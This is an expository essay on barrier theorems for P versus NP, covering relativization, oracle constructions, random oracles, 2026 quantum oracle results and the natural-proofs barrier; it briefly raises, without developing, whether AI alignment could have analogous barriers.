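# Barrier theorems in P versus NP, and whether alignment problems could have them

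## What a barrier theorem is, and the question P versus NP asks

A barrier theorem is a proof that no argument of a specified kind can settle a specified question. The three best-known barriers, relativization, natural proofs and algebrization, concern whether P equals NP. This is the central question of computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires. Each barrier rules out a family of methods that had already succeeded on easier problems.

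P versus NP has been open for 55 years, and the barriers may or may not be the real reason. Several problems solved in 2026 offer a way to check whether a barrier explains why a problem stays open. A second question is whether AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, has barrier theorems of its own or only problems that nobody has solved yet.

### Finding and checking

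Suppose someone at Meta wants a list of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that graph theorists call a clique. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A computer can quickly check a proposed list by looking up all 44,850 pairs of people in it. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and even a network of only 1,000 people contains more than 10^263 such groups.

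Complexity theorists make "quick" precise by asking how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if its step count is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. Exponential functions such as 2^n grow much faster. At n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Formally, a problem L is in NP if there are a polynomial-time program M and a polynomial p such that an input x is a yes-case exactly when some string w, of length p(|x|), makes M accept the pair (x, w). For cliques, x is the network and the desired group size k, and w is the list of names. The size k has to be part of the input because, if it were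 fixed at 300, trying every group in a network of n people would take roughly n^300 steps, which is impractical but still polynomial.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can find the answer unaided can ignore the certificate. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P.

The n^300 case shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can be impractical. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, examine why the field still draws the line at polynomial time. Polynomial time stays the same class under any reasonable change of machine, and chaining two polynomial-time procedures gives another. High exponents have also tended to fall over time. The first polynomial-time method for linear programming (maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints) took time on the order of n^4, and the current record is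 near n^2.38. Ladha and colleagues count all this as support for the convention but don't call it conclusive, which seems right.

Clique is one of many NP problems called NP-complete. A polynomial-time program for any NP-complete problem would yield polynomial-time programs for everything in NP. 3SAT is also NP-complete. Its input is a list of clauses, each joining up to three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause.

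Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP. In Gasarch's 2019 poll of 124 people, reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, 88% took that side, up from 83% in 2012 and 61% in 2002. Among respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% did. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because 22% answered "don't know" in 2002 and the 2019 form steered people toward yes or no. The share for P = NP also rose slightly, from 9% to 12%.

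The reasons for believing that P and NP differ matter more than the number of experts who believe it. In his survey *P =? NP* (2017), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives most weight to the fact that researchers have shown thousands of problems to be NP-complete and thousands of others to be in P, but have never shown one problem to be both, which would make the classes equal. Some results come very close to doing so. For 3SAT with exactly three variables in each clause, a simple polynomial-time method satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that a polynomial-time method guaranteed to beat 7/8 by any constant margin would give P = NP, even if it worked only on inputs where all the clauses can be satisfied together. If P = NP, it would be an unexplained coincidence that the simple method reaches exactly the fraction that Håstad's theorem identifies.

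Donald Knuth, the most prominent dissenter, objects that the question is only whether an algorithm exists, and that people might never know the algorithm even if it does. This weakens the argument from fifty years of failed searching. It does less to weaken the argument from the pattern of near misses, which depends on where the two lists stop rather than on how hard people looked.

### Circuits and lower bounds

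Much of the work on P versus NP replaces programs with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes a fixed number of input bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates. Unlike a program, a circuit accepts inputs of only one length. Ladha and colleagues remark that we should infer nothing from a 32-bit adder's failure to add 40-bit numbers. Solving a problem with circuits therefore takes a family of them, one for each input length n. P/poly is the class of functions that have such a family in which circuit size grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

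P lies inside P/poly because one can unroll a polynomial-time program into a polynomial-size circuit for each input length. P/poly also contains problems outside P, because its definition requires only that the circuits exist, not that anyone could compute their design. One example is the problem whose yes-cases are the strings of n ones for which the nth program on a list of all programs eventually halts. No program solves this problem, but the circuit for each input length needs only one hard-wired bit.

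The claim that some NP problem lies outside P/poly is, as far as anyone knows, stronger than P ≠ NP. Researchers have mostly tried to prove the stronger claim anyway, because a circuit is a finite diagram that they can analyze with combinatorics. About 91% of those who answered Gasarch's question about this thought that satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits, though many said they were much less sure of this than of P ≠ NP.

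Both statements are lower bounds. A lower bound is a proof that a problem needs at least a certain amount of time, circuit size or another resource. It has to rule out every algorithm that uses less, including ones that make no sense, while an upper bound needs only one good algorithm. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes an absurd test for cliques that lists the network's eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from the network, and looks for two at prime positions in the list that differ by more than 1/k. The test does not work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule it out along with infinitely many others.

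It is easy to prove that hard functions exist, and Claude Shannon did so in 1949 by counting. There are 2^(2^n) different functions from n bits to one bit, and fewer than (n + T)^(2T) circuits with at most T NAND gates (an AND followed by a NOT). For n = 10, there are 2^1024 functions but fewer than 2^962 circuits with at most 75 gates. Nearly every function of ten bits therefore needs more than 75 gates, and in general nearly every function of n bits needs on the order of 2^n/n. But the counting argument doesn't identify any particular hard function, so it leaves open whether Clique or 3SAT is one.

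### Diagonalization and the time hierarchy theorem

One technique does handle infinitely many programs at once and produces a definite hard problem. Diagonalization means building a problem that differs from every machine on a list, each on at least one input. Alan Turing used it in the 1930s, and in the 1960s Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns scaled it down to programs with a time limit. Their time hierarchy theorem establishes that programs with sufficiently more time can solve more problems. A special case is that P is strictly smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time (2 raised to some polynomial in n). The proof is short:

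1. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so it can serve as an input. Consider inputs that consist of the text of a program M followed by n zeros.
2. Define a problem D on these inputs. Run M on the very input in question for 2^n steps. If M outputs "yes" within that time, the correct answer to D is "no". In every other case it is "yes".
3. D is in EXP, because following M for 2^n steps takes exponential time, bookkeeping included.
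4. Now suppose that some program M solves D in polynomial time. Choose n so large that 2^n exceeds M's running time on its own text followed by n zeros. The run then reaches M's output, and by the definition of D the correct answer is the opposite. M is wrong on that input, so it does not solve D after all.

The same argument separates time n^99 from time n^100. It also bears on P versus NP. Exponential time is enough to try every possible certificate, so NP lies between P and EXP. Since P ≠ EXP, either P ≠ NP or NP ≠ EXP (or both), but the theorem doesn't show which.

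An obvious next step would be to build a diagonal problem inside NP, but nobody has found a way to do this. Certificates for the problem's yes-answers would have to be checkable within one fixed polynomial time bound, yet no program running in polynomial time, whatever the degree, could be able to solve it. The proof only runs M and reverses its output, without examining how M works.

### The form of a barrier theorem

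Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, describes the general form of a barrier theorem as "Technique X will not suffice to prove Y". Such a theorem needs a question, a technique class, and a proof that nothing in the class settles the question. The technique class is the exactly defined family of arguments or methods that the theorem rules out. Defining it is much of the work, because a term like "diagonalization" ordinarily names a style of proof, which is too loosely defined to prove a theorem about.

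To prove something about all arguments of a kind, including those nobody has thought of, researchers usually ask what else such arguments would prove. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P ≠ NP that relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random 3SAT problems. As Aaronson recounts, skeptics pointed out that solutions to random XORSAT problems have the same properties. XORSAT is a variant in P whose clauses are linear equations modulo 2. A sound argument of Deolalikar's type would have shown this easy problem to be hard, so the critics knew the manuscript contained an error before anyone had located it. A barrier theorem applies similar reasoning to a whole class of techniques. If any argument in the class settled the question, an argument of the same kind would establish something false, or something that researchers have strong grounds to think false.

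A barrier theorem applies to every technique in its class and no others. Aaronson suggests reading the barriers as proofs that P ≠ NP does not follow from certain limited systems of axioms that capture the power of those techniques, though for natural proofs the match is only approximate. Complexity theorists already have results that go beyond each of these systems, so the barriers show limits of the techniques, not of mathematics as a whole.

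An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing can meet a stated set of conditions. The standard example is Turing's theorem on the halting problem, which shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. A proof of P ≠ NP would also be an impossibility theorem, because it would show that no polynomial-time program solves 3SAT. The barriers, by contrast, are theorems about attempts to prove P ≠ NP.

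Turing's proof excluded infinitely many algorithms in a page or so, so the need to do that alone doesn't explain why P ≠ NP is hard to prove, though it is a popular explanation. On Aaronson's account, P ≠ NP is harder because the proof must make a quantitative distinction. A randomized algorithm solves 3SAT in about (4/3)^n steps for n variables, much faster than trying all 2^n assignments, and a proof has to rule out polynomial-time algorithms without also ruling out this one.

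Independence is closer in form to a barrier. A statement is independent of a system of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor disprove it. A famous example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all sets of whole numbers. Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* explains the two parts of the independence proof. Kurt Gödel showed that adding the hypothesis to the standard axioms of set theory creates no contradiction unless the axioms already contained one, and Paul Cohen showed the same for its negation.

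Independence could be called a barrier whose technique class is every proof from the standard axioms, but getting past it would require new axioms rather than just a different technique. Nobody has shown that P versus NP is independent, and in the 2017 survey Aaronson thought it unlikely. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi found that if the techniques behind the known independence proofs for arithmetic worked on P ≠ NP, there would be algorithms for NP-complete problems that are barely slower than polynomial on infinitely many input lengths.

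Experts also remark that a method seems stuck, and these remarks are easy to confuse with barriers because the two often appear together. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in June 2026 that simulation and diagonalization will not settle P versus NP, and in the next sentence that circuit complexity, proof complexity and algebraic geometry have bogged down far below the full power of polynomial time. A theorem, relativization, supports the first claim. The second is an experienced researcher's summary of progress so far, and a good idea next month could make it obsolete without anyone having made a mistake. Gasarch observes that people in the field would really like a proof that known techniques will not solve a problem, so that they know to look for new ones. But "known techniques" is not an exactly defined class, and the barrier theorems cover only the parts of it that someone has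 defined.

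## Relativization: why diagonalization alone cannot settle P versus NP

The proof of the time hierarchy theorem treats the program M as a black box. *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) showed that arguments of this kind can prove neither P = NP nor P ≠ NP. This was the first of the three barriers.

### Oracles

An oracle is an imagined device that answers membership questions about a fixed set of strings in one step. To query it, a machine writes a string on a special tape and enters a query state. The machine's next state is "yes" if the string belongs to the set and "no" if it doesn't. The set can be any set of strings, even one that no program can compute. For example, a machine whose oracle is the set of all halting programs can solve the halting problem with a single query. One alignment proposal treats a human judge's answers as an oracle.

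For a set A, P^A and NP^A are the versions of P and NP in which every program, including those that check certificates, has oracle A. A query takes one step, but the program must first write out the string, so it cannot query strings longer than its running time.

A proof relativizes if it stays valid when every machine in it gets the same oracle. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem relativizes. If M and the program that solves the diagonal problem D both have oracle A, the program can still simulate M step by step, making the same query whenever M makes one. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so P^A ≠ EXP^A for every set A.

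### An oracle that makes P and NP equal

The first half of the theorem uses an oracle so strong that certificates no longer help. PSPACE is the class of problems that programs can solve with memory polynomial in n, however long they take. Like NP, it has complete problems, to which every problem in the class translates in polynomial time. One of them asks whether a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ..." is true, where each variable is true or false and a logical formula follows the quantifiers. Let A be the set of true statements of this form.

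1. P^A contains all of PSPACE. To solve a PSPACE problem, a program translates the input into such a statement and queries A once.
2. NP^A contains P^A, just as NP contains P.
3. PSPACE contains NP^A. A program with polynomial memory and no oracle can try every certificate in turn, reusing the same memory each time. Where the check calls for a query to A, the program works out the answer itself, and polynomial memory is enough for that.

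The chain starts and ends with PSPACE, so all the classes in it are the same, and P^A = NP^A.

### An oracle that separates them

The second half needs a set B and a problem that is in NP^B but not in P^B. The construction here slightly simplifies the one Baker and colleagues used. Let L be the problem whose yes-cases are the strings 1^n (n ones in a row) such that B contains at least one string of length n. L is in NP^B for every B, because any string of length n in B is a certificate that one query can check.

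To keep L out of P^B, we go through a list of all polynomial-time programs that use an oracle and extend B a little for each one. Suppose the next program, M, runs for at most n^3 steps, and that earlier programs queried only strings shorter than 20 symbols.

1. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of length 20. On the input 1^20, M runs for at most 8,000 steps, so it can query at most 8,000 of them.
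2. Run M on 1^20 and answer its queries from B as it stands. B has no strings of length 20 yet, so every query about one gets the answer "no".
3. If M outputs "yes", keep all strings of length 20 out of B for good. The right answer is then "no".
4. If M outputs "no", choose one of the 1,040,576 or more strings of length 20 that M did not query and add it to B. The right answer is now "yes". M still outputs "no", because every answer it received is the same as before.

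Either way, M is wrong on 1^20. The next program needs a length above 8,000, since M could have queried strings up to that length, and adding one of them later might change M's output. Baker and colleagues use a length above 2^20. A suitable length always exists because 2^n eventually overtakes any polynomial (it exceeds n^3 from n = 10 onward). Once B is complete, every program on the list is wrong on at least one input, so L is not in P^B.

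This construction is a diagonalization, and it works because we only have to count queries. M has queried fewer than 1% of the strings, no matter how it processes the answers. Nobody has a comparable argument for 3SAT, where the program can read the whole formula and the difficulty is working out what follows from it.

### What the two oracles rule out

A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would stay valid if every machine in it were given the oracle A. It would then prove that P^A ≠ NP^A, which is false, so no such proof exists. A relativizing proof that P = NP can't exist either, because with oracle B it would prove that P^B = NP^B, which is also false.

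The theorem allows a proof that consists mostly of diagonalization, as long as at least one step fails for some oracle. Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that "ordinary diagonalization methods" would produce a problem in NP but not in P. They also doubted that any general method could simulate certificate-checking machines in polynomial time, because such a method would presumably work with oracles too. They advised studying specific, natural problems instead.

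Losing the relativizing proofs means losing a great deal. Aaronson explains why so many proofs relativize: they have one machine simulate another step by step, without examining the internal structure of either. The following theorems all hold relative to every oracle:

- The hierarchy theorems for time and for memory, including P ≠ EXP.
- Ravi Kannan's theorem that some problem in NEXP^NP has no polynomial-size circuits. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time, and the superscript gives its machines an oracle for an NP-complete problem.
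- Seinosuke Toda's theorem that a polynomial-time program with an oracle for counting solutions can solve everything in the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes that starts with P and NP.
- The theorem that PP is closed under intersection. PP contains the problems that some randomized polynomial-time program answers correctly with probability above 1/2, and the theorem says that if two problems are in PP, so is the problem of whether both answers are "yes".

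In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow looked back on nearly two decades and hundreds of results. He wrote that all of them relativized except some about interactive proofs, the best known being IP = PSPACE. This probably slightly overstates how many relativized, because there were older exceptions involving machines with limited memory.

For almost every open question about how the major classes relate, researchers have found an oracle for each possible answer, so no relativizing proof can settle it. The barrier also applies to goals far more modest than proving P ≠ NP. Christopher Wilson built an oracle relative to which every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits. So although Kannan's theorem relativizes, a proof of the same lower bound for NEXP, which is only slightly lower in the exponential hierarchy, cannot.

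### Axioms for relativizing proofs

Proofs are not usually written in a form that makes it obvious whether they stay valid with an oracle. For years "relativizing technique" was an informal label, and researchers checked each proof by hand. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani defined the term with axioms in an unpublished 1992 manuscript. Kolokolova's *Complexity Barriers as Independence* (2016) gives a full account of the manuscript.

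They start from a definition of polynomial time that does not involve machines. In 1964 Alan Cobham listed some basic functions on numbers, such as addition, multiplication and reading off a single bit, and some ways of making new functions from old ones. One can feed one function's output into another, pair two outputs, or define a function step by step along the digits of its input, provided that the output's length stays below a fixed polynomial. Cobham showed that the polynomial-time functions are the smallest class that contains the basic functions and is closed under these operations.

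Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani drop the word "smallest", so a class can satisfy the conditions and also contain extra functions of any difficulty. They add two axioms, which require that outputs always have polynomial length and that the class contain a universal function, one that can run any function in the class when given a large enough time allowance. The classes that satisfy all the axioms are exactly the classes of functions computable in polynomial time with some oracle. Adding an oracle to the polynomial-time functions preserves all the axioms. Conversely, for any class that satisfies them, an oracle that supplies the individual bits of the universal function's outputs is enough to compute everything in the class in polynomial time.

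A relativizing proof is then one that uses no information about polynomial time beyond these axioms. They imply the time hierarchy theorem but don't settle P versus NP, because the oracles A and B provide two models of the axioms with opposite answers. This is an independence theorem, and it holds because the axioms state too little about computation. The question stays undecided however much ordinary mathematics the rest of the theory contains. *Affine Relativization*, a later paper, adds that any proof that a statement holds relative to every oracle is essentially a relativizing proof of the statement.

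Hartmanis and John Hopcroft had already used the two oracles in 1976 to show that a peculiar question is independent of standard set theory. They wrote a program that defines a set C and searches through all proofs in set theory. If it finds a proof that P^C ≠ NP^C, it makes C agree with A from that point on, and if it finds a proof that P^C = NP^C, it makes C agree with B. Either proof would make its own conclusion false, so if set theory is consistent, it contains neither. The program then never finds a proof, so C is the empty set and P^C is P. The independence comes from the roundabout description of C, so it gives little reason to expect that P versus NP is independent too.

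### What oracle results are evidence of

Complexity theorists have never doubted the theorem, but they have disagreed about how much to infer from it. In 1984 Hopcroft observed that nobody had ever solved a problem with two conflicting oracles, and reported that the field generally considered such problems "beyond the current state of mathematics". *Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, describes how finding a pair of conflicting oracles became a standard way to show that a problem was out of reach.

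Results on interactive proofs at the end of 1989 showed that an oracle can correctly identify which methods will fail and still be a bad guide to what is true. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had published an oracle relative to which some problems with short certificates for their no-answers have no interactive proof, and had conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. Fortnow and three others then proved that, without an oracle, every such problem has an interactive proof.

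Hartmanis and colleagues argue that the field should have noticed much earlier that some proofs do not relativize. In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that machines with f(n) cells of memory can solve more problems than machines with f(n) steps of time. They first showed that a machine with only f(n)/log f(n) cells can simulate any run of f(n) steps, and then applied the hierarchy theorem for memory. The proof combines simulation with diagonalization, yet the theorem fails relative to some oracles. The simulation relies on the fact that each step of a computation changes only a few cells near the machine's reading heads, whereas a single oracle answer can depend on a string as long as the whole run. The barrier therefore excludes diagonalization only when it is combined with simulations that ignore how the simulated machine works.

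Another objection is that the separating oracle depends on unequal access. A program in P^B makes only polynomially many queries, but a program in NP^B can make exponentially many across all its possible certificates. Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman showed that if machines for NP may make only polynomially many queries over all certificates together, then finding any oracle that separates P from NP would prove P ≠ NP. Baker and colleagues had noted a similar limit in the original paper. Their proofs no longer work if the oracle is a tape that lists the set's members in order, so that a program has to wind along it to look anything up. In that case, P = NP would imply P^X = NP^X for every X.

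This complaint is a good reason not to treat the separating oracle as evidence that P and NP really differ. It weakens the barrier less, because the oracle that blocks proofs of P ≠ NP is A, which makes the classes equal, and the extra queries give NP no advantage relative to A.

Fortnow accepts that the details of oracle access matter and that people had misread some oracle results. For machines with limited memory, for example, it is unclear whether the query tape should count as memory, and either choice produces oddities. The 1977 theorem is about such machines, so it is a less clean counterexample than it first appears. Fortnow also used the point about access against Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani, who had traced the non-relativizing theorems to "local checkability", the fact that one can verify a computation by looking at small pieces of its written record. Their checker had too little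 time to write out a long query. When Fortnow let it point to a stretch of the record instead, local checkability held relative to every oracle.

Fortnow defends using oracles to direct research. Three researchers proved the theorem about PP partly because no one had found an oracle against it, which encouraged them to keep looking for a proof. Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser tried to build an oracle relative to which interactive proofs gain power when the verifier keeps its random choices secret. The way the attempt failed led them to a proof that secrecy adds no power. When Noam Nisan found an interactive proof with several provers for a problem that had an oracle against it, researchers knew from the oracle that some step in the proof was new. Fortnow and others located the step and used it again. Allender (1990), in *Oracles versus proof techniques that do not relativize*, likewise argued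 that many oracle constructions remained informative. This reading, which treats an oracle as a test to run on a proposed method, seems right.

### Random oracles

In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill hoped to learn more from oracles by choosing them at random instead of designing them. A random oracle is a set of strings in which a separate fair coin flip decides whether each string is included. They proved that P^R ≠ NP^R with probability 1 for a random oracle R. Since a random set has no structure to exploit, they proposed the random oracle hypothesis, which says that whatever holds with probability 1 for a random oracle also holds with no oracle. If it were true, their theorem would have proved P ≠ NP.

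Stuart Kurtz soon found counterexamples, but they looked artificial, and many researchers still believed some form of the hypothesis. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gave one that was hard to dismiss. Its counterexample concerns IP, the class of problems whose yes-answers an all-powerful but untrusted prover can demonstrate, with high probability, to a randomized polynomial-time verifier by exchanging messages with it. IP equals PSPACE, but for a random oracle R, IP^R and PSPACE^R differ with probability 1.

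Their proof uses the question of whether R contains an odd number of strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all 2^n strings and keep count. A verifier has time for only polynomially many queries, so for nearly every oracle it is unlikely to query some string. Adding or removing that string reverses the right answer but hardly changes the verifier's behavior, so the verifier cannot be right in both cases. At each large enough length, the verifier therefore fails on at least a third of the possible oracles. The chance that it succeeds at k widely spaced lengths is at most (2/3)^k, which is about 0.03% for k = 20 and approaches zero as k grows.

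Fortnow thinks the hypothesis should never have been plausible. A random set contains a great deal of information, and these proofs first fix the set and then choose a problem that depends on it. The empty oracle contains no information, so there is no reason for the two cases to match. Small changes in definition can also change the outcome. Chang and colleagues define a class similar to IP, IPP, that equals PSPACE relative to every oracle.

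### Oracle results from 2026

Researchers still build oracles to find out which methods a problem requires, and a recent series of results concerns quantum computers. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Because BQP lies inside PSPACE, and PSPACE equals IP, an ordinary computer can in principle check a quantum computation by questioning a prover. But that prover needs far more power than a quantum computer has. Researchers have not known for decades whether an efficient quantum computer could convince an ordinary one that its answers are correct without relying on cryptographic assumptions.

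*A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) proposed using relativization as a stand-in for the prover's efficiency. It showed that a classical verifier can check BQP problems relative to every oracle with the help of several provers who cannot communicate with one another (the class for such protocols is MIP). *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) then showed that a single prover is not enough by constructing an oracle relative to which BQP is not contained in IP.

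Their oracle encodes Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether a function f is correlated with the Fourier transform of another function g, when both are available only through queries. With one query, a quantum algorithm gains a constant advantage over guessing. A classical verifier, even with the best possible prover, accepts correlated pairs and random pairs with probabilities whose difference shrinks exponentially in n. This bound holds even for some protocols with exponentially many rounds. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize (2026)* extends the separation to problems that quantum computers solve without error, using at most three queries.

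Bouland and colleagues suggest that their oracle may be a "partial explanation for the lack of progress" on classical checking of quantum computers, and they are right to be cautious. BQP ⊆ IP is a theorem, so the oracle again limits the methods of proof without casting doubt on the statement. Whether a protocol relativizes is also an imperfect guide to whether its provers are efficient. The multi-prover protocol relativizes, yet its provers still seem to need much more than quantum power. The oracle does establish that any efficient single-prover protocol must contain a non-relativizing ingredient. Urmila Mahadev's 2018 protocol, which has an efficient prover but depends on a cryptographic assumption, contains two such ingredients.

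The same oracle separates IP from MIP, which settles a question about interactive proofs. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow recalls asking in his 1989 doctoral thesis whether any such oracle exists. Within about a year, proofs that IP equals PSPACE and MIP equals NEXP gave strong evidence that the classes differ without an oracle. Neither proof relativizes, so they did not help with the oracle question, which stayed open for 37 years.

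## Natural proofs: why the usual circuit arguments would break cryptography

After the relativization barrier, many researchers in the 1980s turned from programs to Boolean circuits, hoping to prove that some NP problem lies outside P/poly. They proved strong lower bounds for restricted kinds of circuit and hoped to remove the restrictions one by one. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave evidence in *Natural Proofs* (1999, first released in 1994) that this plan could not work for general circuits. Nearly every lower bound known at the time contained a fast test for hard functions. Such a test for general circuits would break cryptography that most experts believe is secure.

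### Parity and constant-depth circuits

One way to restrict circuits is to forbid NOT gates. Razborov proved in 1985 that such circuits, called monotone, need more than polynomial size to solve Clique. But Aaronson notes that the method fails once a circuit has a few NOT gates.

Another way is to limit the depth, which is the number of layers of gates between the inputs and the output. AC0 is the class of functions that have polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that parity is not in AC0. Parity is the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The proof simplifies a supposed circuit by fixing inputs at random:

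1. Suppose that a polynomial-size circuit of depth d computes the parity of n bits. Choose most of the inputs at random and fix each one to 0 or 1 with a coin flip.
2. An AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one of its inputs is 0. If the gate reads 100 variables and each has a 90% chance of being fixed, the chance that none of them becomes 0 is 0.55^100, or about 1 in 10^26. OR gates are just as likely to receive a 1. Nearly all the wide gates next to the inputs therefore become constants, and the gates that survive read only a few variables.
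3. Fix more inputs at random. An OR of narrow ANDs now usually equals some AND of narrow ORs, and rewriting it that way merges two layers into one. Johan Håstad's Switching Lemma bounds the probability that this fails.
4. After about d rounds, the circuit depends on only a constant number of variables, although roughly n^(1/d) are still free. Fixing those few as well makes its output constant.
5. Parity never becomes constant while any variable is free, because flipping that variable flips the answer. The circuit therefore doesn't compute parity.

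The first versions of this proof gave lower bounds only slightly above polynomial. Håstad improved the bound to 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates for some constant c > 0, which matches the size of the best circuits for parity except for the value of c.

In 1987 Razborov and Roman Smolensky extended the lower bounds to constant-depth circuits that also have gates that count modulo a prime. Their method approximates a circuit by a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. It doesn't work for gates that count modulo 6, because no field has six elements. The obvious plan was to handle those gates next, then constant-depth circuits with majority gates (a class called TC0), then circuits of logarithmic depth, and finally all of P/poly.

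### Constructivity, largeness and usefulness

Razborov and Rudich looked at what these proofs establish about functions other than parity. A function of n bits has a truth table of 2^n bits, which lists its output on every input. The proofs identify a property of truth tables that parity has and that no function with small circuits has. A natural property against P/poly is one that meets three conditions:

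- **Constructivity.** Some algorithm decides from the truth table whether a function has the property, in time polynomial in 2^n (that is, 2^(O(n))).
- **Largeness.** At least a fraction 2^(−O(n)) of all functions of n bits have the property.
- **Usefulness.** Any sequence of functions with the property, one for each n, needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

Only some part of the property needs to meet the first two conditions. A lower-bound proof is natural if it contains such a property "more or less explicitly". Razborov and Rudich concede that this phrase is imprecise, but their theorems are about the properties, which they define exactly.

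A function of 10 inputs has a truth table of 1,024 bits. A test that takes quadratic time in the length of the table needs about a million steps, and a cubic-time test needs about a billion. Both tests count as constructive, but testing for hardness by trying all the small circuits that Shannon counted does not.

The parity proof supplies a property that meets all three conditions. A function has this property, Φ, if it never becomes constant when we fix all but k of its inputs. For n = 10 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose the five free inputs and 32 ways to set the others, which makes 8,064 cases. Each case leaves 32 entries of the truth table, so a computer can check Φ with 258,048 lookups. In general, the check takes 2^(O(n)) lookups, so Φ is constructive.

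Φ is also large. In a random function, the 32 entries in a given case are all equal with probability 2/2^32. Adding this probability over all 8,064 cases shows that fewer than 4 functions in a million lack Φ. Φ is useful against AC0 because, by steps 1 to 4, every function in AC0 eventually lacks Φ as n grows, provided that k grows with n at a suitable rate.

Other proofs took more work to fit into the definition. The obvious property in Smolensky's proof is that no low-degree polynomial approximates the function well, and nobody knows a fast test for this. Razborov and Rudich replaced it with a condition on the rank of a matrix, which is quick to compute. For every function f, either f or the sum of f and parity modulo 2 has the new property, so at least half of all functions have it. They looked for a lower bound against circuits with NOT gates whose proof could not be made to fit the definition,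 and did not find one.

They also gave a reason to expect largeness. Many lower-bound proofs assign each function f a number μ(f) that measures how complicated it is. The measure is at most 1 for a single variable or its negation, and the measure of the AND or OR of two functions is at most the sum of their measures. This makes μ(f) a lower bound on the size of any formula for f, where a formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate. Suppose μ(f) is at least c for one function f. Let g be a random function, and let h be the function that outputs 1 exactly where f and g differ. Then f = (g AND NOT h) OR (h AND NOT g), so μ(f) is at most the sum of the measures of g, h and their negations.

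Each of those four functions is uniformly random on its own. If more than 3/4 of all functions had measure below c/4, there would be some g for which all four did, and μ(f) would be below c. So at least a quarter of all functions have measure c/4 or more. Lipton (2009), in *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?*, calls this sort of effect a drag-along principle. It is as if a proof that one number is prime also had to prove that many unrelated numbers are prime.

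### Why a natural property breaks pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions f_s, one for each secret key s. The key is a random string of length polynomial in n, and a polynomial-time program computes f_s(x) from s and x. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish f_s from a random function. Such functions are basic tools for encryption because anyone with the key can compute the outputs, which look like noise to everyone else.

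A natural property Φ against P/poly would distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones. Fixing any key s in the circuit that computes the pseudorandom functions gives polynomial-size circuits for f_s. By usefulness, f_s lacks Φ once n is large enough. By largeness, a truly random function has Φ with probability at least 2^(−cn) for some constant c. By constructivity, we can test for Φ in time 2^(O(n)). For large enough n, this test never accepts a pseudorandom function but sometimes accepts a random one.

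An algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n)) can threaten a cipher because n here is the length of the function's input, and the key can be much longer. Razborov and Rudich made this precise using a construction by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. It starts from a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches k random bits into 2k bits that look random. The hardness of G is the smallest S for which some circuit of size at most S accepts G's output and 2k random bits with probabilities that differ by at least 1/S.

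To compute f_s(x), apply G to the k-bit key s. Keep the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0 and the right half if it is 1. Apply G to that half, use the second bit of x to choose again, and continue through all n bits. The output is the first bit of the final string. The possible choices form a binary tree with 2^n leaves, one for each entry in the truth table of f_s.

We compare this tree with one in which every leaf holds independent random bits. We can turn the random tree into the original in 2^n − 1 steps, each of which replaces a pair of random strings with the output of G on a random string. The test for Φ accepts the two trees with probabilities that differ by at least 2^(−cn), so at least one step must change the probability by about 2^(−(c+1)n). The test therefore yields a circuit of size 2^(O(n)) that distinguishes G's output from random bits.

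The last step is to choose n much smaller than k. Setting n = k^δ gives a circuit of size 2^(O(k^δ)) for every δ > 0. So if some generator in P/poly has hardness 2^(k^ε) for a fixed ε > 0, there is no natural property against P/poly.

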